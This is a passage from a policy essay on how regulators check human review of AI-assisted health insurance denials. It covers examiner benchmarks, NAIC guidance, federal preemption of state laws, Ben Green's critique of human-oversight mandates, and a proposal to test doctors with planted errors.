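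State examiners also tolerate some errors. Their handbook sets a general benchmark of 7% for errors in handling claims and 10% for most other practices. If an insurer's doctors left 5% of files unread, a sample of 100 denials would contain seven or fewer unread files about 87% of the time, so the insurer would usually pass. Out of 10,000 denials, 500 would have had no real review. A benchmark that makes sense for late letters and clerical mistakes seems too lenient for a review that the law requires in every case.

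The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which brings together the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin in December 2023 to make checks on AI more consistent. About half the states have since issued it in some form. The bulletin tells insurers to keep a written programme for governing their AI tools, including those they buy from vendors, and warns that examiners may ask for records of how the insurer tested them.

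The NAIC has also drafted an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, a set of questions for examiners. Its four parts cover how much the insurer uses AI, how it governs that use, details of its high-risk systems, and the data that go into them. The NAIC planned to test the tool in about a dozen states during 2026 before deciding whether to adopt it more widely.

These questions would help a regulator that does not know which insurers use AI or for what. But the insurer supplies the answers, and Ana's insurer could truthfully report that a licensed doctor makes every denial. To discover the five seconds, an examiner would have to request the access logs for a random sample of denials. Better still, the examiner could plant some wrong recommendations and see whether the doctors catch them.

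### Federal limits on state laws

Even a strict state law leaves out many patients. Federal law displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans, which is why a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth. Another federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), largely exempts employers from state regulation if they pay their workers' medical claims from their own funds, even when an insurer processes the claims. More than half of US workers with insurance through their job are in these self-funded plans. Federal rules require the plans to consult a health professional when a worker appeals a denial that involved medical judgment, but not before the first denial. If Ana worked for such an employer, neither SB 1120 nor HB 2175 would normally protect her.

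The Trump administration wants to limit state AI laws more generally. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. That December the president signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the two insurance laws remain in force unless a court strikes them down or Congress overrides them. Congress was considering AI legislation in May 2026, when KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) listed areas to watch.

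Arizona's law would probably survive a general ban on state AI rules because it regulates medical directors and does not mention software. California's SB 1120 is more vulnerable because a ban could remove its provisions on AI tools, including the state's right to inspect those tools. A ban would be less likely to affect the provision that lets only a licensed professional deny care. Both states could also cite the McCarran-Ferguson Act, a 1945 federal law. It generally protects state insurance regulation from federal laws that do not specifically concern insurance, although Congress can make exceptions.

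### Whether oversight rules excuse bad tools

Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar, argues that laws like these can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, including Article 22. He argues that people generally cannot provide the oversight these policies require, because they do not reliably spot a tool's mistakes or know when to overrule it, and that the policies encourage the use of tools that would otherwise be too unreliable or controversial by letting governments and vendors promise that a person will catch the errors. When an error does get through, governments and vendors can blame that person.

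The experiments on recruiters support the first step, since recruiters with the 85% tool seem to have missed nearly half of its mistakes. Cigna's PxDx fits the second step. Batch signing met the states' rules on medical review, at least formally, and gave the software's output a doctor's authority without obviously making it more accurate.

But those rules also gave critics something to enforce. Without them, Maryland's regulator would have had no grounds to question rubber-stamping. Similarly, the remaining claims against UnitedHealth depend on its promise that clinicians would make decisions. A legal duty to review makes an identifiable person and company responsible, which matters even when the review itself is poor. Green would reply that it can make the wrong person responsible, since a doctor with a quota of several hundred cases an hour may take the blame for a workload that a manager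 chose. SB 1120 avoids some of this by placing its duties and penalties on the health plan, as well as requiring the letter to name the responsible professional.

Another defence of human review is that it protects people whose circumstances a tool was not designed to handle. Ana's physiotherapist recorded a fact that the prediction had not used, and a doctor who opened the file could have acted on it immediately. Someone only has to read what is unusual about the patient, so this protection works even if doctors are generally poor at judging the tool. That is why California's list of things to consider protects patients better than a rule that only requires a human to be involved.

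Green wants an agency to justify using a tool at all and to show evidence that its planned oversight works. Adoption would then depend on a democratic review of that case. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest a related change to the EU rules. The technical standards for AI tools would refer to the latest research on how people work with them and would hold both providers and deployers accountable.

Testing doctors with planted errors could meet much of Green's objection if the results had consequences. A state could require an insurer to test its doctors on 100 wrong recommendations before it introduced a tool, and again each year. If the doctors caught only 50, the state could stop the insurer from using the tool for denials until it had given them more time, changed the screen or fixed the tool. This would not settle Green's question of whether the insurer should use the tool at all, because the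 tool could still recommend denying care on unfair grounds even if doctors caught most of its factual mistakes.
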